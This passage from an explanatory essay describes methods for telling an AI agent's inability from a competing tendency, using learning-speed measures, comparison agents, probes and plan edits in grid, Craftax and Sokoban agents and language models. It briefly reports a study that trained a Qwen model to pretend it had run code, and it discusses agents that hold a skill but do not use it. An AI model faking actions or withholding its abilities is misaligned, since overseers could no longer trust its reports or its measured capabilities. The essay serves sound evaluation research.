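Here θᵢ₋₁ is the model just before it trains on example i, ℓ is its loss on that example, and θ* is the fully trained model. The result, called the excess description length, is the amount of information about the task that the model has learned.

Two hypothetical grid agents learn from 100 demonstrated turns at junctions with two ways on. Both start by guessing, which gives a loss of 1 bit per turn, and both end at 0.1 bits. The first agent guesses for five turns and then drops straight to 0.1 bits, so its losses add up to 14.5 bits. Subtracting the final loss over all 100 turns (100 × 0.1 = 10 bits) leaves an excess description length of 4.5 bits. The second improves steadily over all 100 turns, so its losses add up to about 55 bits and its excess description length is about 45 bits. The agents looked equally unskilled at the start, but the second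 had to learn about ten times as much information.

A small figure still doesn't prove that the agent had the ability. Donoway and colleagues show that a single example can remove many bits of uncertainty about the rule behind the data. If the way to the flag is "turn left at every junction", an agent that has never entered the side corridor may learn the route almost at once. They also warn that models often improve quickly at first because they are learning the answer format. For the grid agent, the equivalent would be learning what the row number in the command means. That would fix an unregistered subgoal, not a refusal.

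Slow learning is ambiguous too, because it can reflect a weak tendency as well as a weak skill. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) studied behaviours that language models can produce but produce at different rates. They trained Google's Gemma model to express distress, which it already tends to do in long conversations, and to answer English questions in Greek. Training 5% of the adjustable parameters brought out nearly as much distress as training all of them, but Greek required at least 25%. If Gemma could already write Greek, the difference came from what it tends to do. Similarly, an agent that knows the route to the flag but has a strong tendency to head for the exit may be slow to learn to go to the flag.

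### What a comparison agent adds

Learning speed depends on many things, so a single figure means little without a comparison. Kane and colleagues compared each model with similar models that lacked the behaviour, or compared the behaviour with unrelated ones in the same model. When they trained a Qwen model to pretend that it had run code, training 5% of the parameters had 64% of the effect of training all of them. It had no effect for angry outbursts or recommending hard drugs. An extensive search had found prompts that led the untrained model to fake running code, but none that led to the other two behaviours.

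The amount of training also matters. With too few parameters, the models learned nothing, and with too many, the models without the behaviour caught up with those that had it. An evaluator who trains an agent until it succeeds may therefore erase the difference she wanted to measure. This is a concern for the Craftax study, which used 50 million steps and compared the altered agent with the original and with the retrained copies. Training a new network for 50 million steps on each reward would show whether that much training is enough to create the skill.

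For the grid agent, several comparisons would be useful. These are invented figures for how many training runs each agent needs before it touches the flag 80% of the time:

| Agent | Training runs needed |
|---|---|
| The agent that missed the flag | 200 |
| The same kind of network with no earlier training | 50,000 |
| An agent trained only in mazes without winding corridors | 4,000 |
| An agent that can walk winding corridors but has a strong tendency to head for the exit | 150 |

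The untrained network shows that the task isn't trivial, but any trained agent can easily beat it because it can already recognize walls and move around. The agent from mazes without winding corridors is a better comparison. It has the same general skills as the original agent, so its 4,000 runs estimate how long it takes to learn the corridors. If it had needed only 250, the original agent's 200 would be no evidence that it could already navigate them. The last agent shows how long it takes to overcome a strong tendency to head for the exit when an agent already has the skill.

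The experimenter can also avoid teaching the route. She rewards the agent for touching flags in straight corridors it can already walk, and never lets it practise in the winding ones. If it then touches a flag at the back of a winding corridor, it can't have learned the route from this training, though it may have learned to use the command. If it fails, it may be unable to walk the corridor, or it may have learned to go to flags only in straight ones.

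### Reading the agent's network

The third substitute is to look for the subgoal, the competing objective or the plan inside the network. The usual tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict something from the network's internal activity. For the Craftax agent, probes did no better than predictions from the raw observation, because the scene and the agent's inventory usually show what to do next.

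*Searching for Goals* concludes that the agent doesn't represent its goals explicitly. That goes a little too far, since a network could represent a goal that is also obvious from the scene, and the two kinds of probe would then perform equally well. Edits based on the probes also failed to redirect the agent, which is better evidence, though the edits may have been too weak or in the wrong place. A more informative test would use scenes that leave the goal open, such as one maze with two possible commands.

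Arghal and colleagues used a probe to find out what GPT-OSS-20B had misunderstood. The probe predicted what was in each square of the grid from the network's activity, and was right about 70% of the time. Together, these predictions form a map of the grid as the model seemed to represent it. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes in the real grid would have been correct on this map. This suggests that the model was heading for the goal but was wrong about where things were, which is a form of inability.

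The 57.9% may be too high, because a wrong map can match a wrong move by luck. In open grids, where two of the four directions are often equally good, the share was as high as 88.4%. In the densest mazes, where usually only one move is good, it was 37.4%. The remaining mistakes aren't necessarily refusals, since the probe may have decoded the map incorrectly.

A probe can also find information that the network doesn't use. When Arghal and colleagues replaced the activity in a single layer at the positions where their probes had read it, the model's moves didn't change. The moves changed only when they edited every layer at once, either at the text of the grid or just before the answer. Researchers have found more selective edits that work in other language models. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, gave a coding model lists of small programming tasks to complete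 in order. They identified parts of the network, called attention heads, whose output described the next task before the model began writing it. When they made 250 of these heads read the task list from a different prompt, the model wrote the code for that prompt's next task about 94% of the time, even in another programming language.

The edit changed which task the model chose without impairing its ability to write code, as a test for refusal requires. But nothing in these prompts competed with the listed tasks, so the experiment doesn't show that the edit would overcome a learned objective. The same work also gives reason for caution when an edit fails. Disabling 122 of the heads had little effect because others took over, and performance fell sharply only when the researchers disabled 250.

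### Editing a plan and finishing the level

Much clearer evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level impossible. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had learned the game by reinforcement learning. They trained linear probes on the network's activations to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later step there and from which direction, and whether it would push a box off the square and which way. These probes did far better than probes on the raw observation. The network therefore contained something like a plan, spread over a grid that matched the board.

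Bush and colleagues then edited the agent's plan. They built 200 levels in which the agent could reach the boxes by a short path or a long one. Without edits, it took the short path. They added the probe's pattern for "never step here" to the squares of the short path, and the pattern for the correct direction to the first square of the long path. They made another 200 levels in which the agent could push a box to its target by a short or a long route, and edited its plan for the box in the same way.

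An edit counted as successful only if the agent both took the longer way and solved the level. The table gives success rates for edits to each of the network's three layers, with random edits of similar strength for comparison.

| Edited layer | Agent takes the long path | With random edits | Agent pushes the box the long way | With random edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
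| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

So the agent usually completed the level. This makes the result much more informative than those from the maze agent and the robot policies. Mini and colleagues scored the edits to the maze agent mainly by the probability of each correct move, and when states were replaced in the robot policies, the arm approached an object but never completed the task. The Sokoban agent could walk the longer path and still solve the puzzle, so inability doesn't explain why it normally took the short one. Bush and colleagues showed this without removing the boxes, the targets or anything else the agent had learned to pursue.

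The random edits are an important control because, with only two paths, any disturbance that keeps the agent off the short one may send it along the other. This happened in roughly 30% of the path levels. Weak edits didn't change the plan, and very strong ones made the agent fail, probably because they pushed its internal activity outside the range it had learned to work with. A failure after an edit can therefore come from the edit itself.

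An edit can also supply some of the missing competence. Bush and colleagues built 200 further levels with one box at the entrance to a corridor and another at the far end. Pushing the nearer box onto a target in the entrance, the obvious first move, blocks the corridor and makes the level impossible. The agent solved none of these levels in normal play. When they added part of the right plan to its network, such as a step into the corridor, it solved levels it had failed.

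The agent's planning hadn't yet reached the end of the corridor when it had to move. When the researchers made it stand still for a few steps first, it had time to extend its plan and could solve most of the levels. Without that extra time it lacked the ability, and the edit replaced the planning it hadn't had time to do. Someone who saw only the edited runs might wrongly conclude that the agent had known how to solve these levels and had preferred the easy push.

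To avoid giving the agent the answer, the experimenter can edit as little of the route as possible. Bush and colleagues stopped adding the direction once the agent stepped onto the first square of the long path, so it had to find the rest itself, although they kept marking the short path as one to avoid. For the grid agent, the experimenter could edit the plan only at the entrance to the side corridor and stop as soon as the agent turns in. If the agent then walks ten squares through corners and dead ends to the flag, the edit can hardly have supplied the route.
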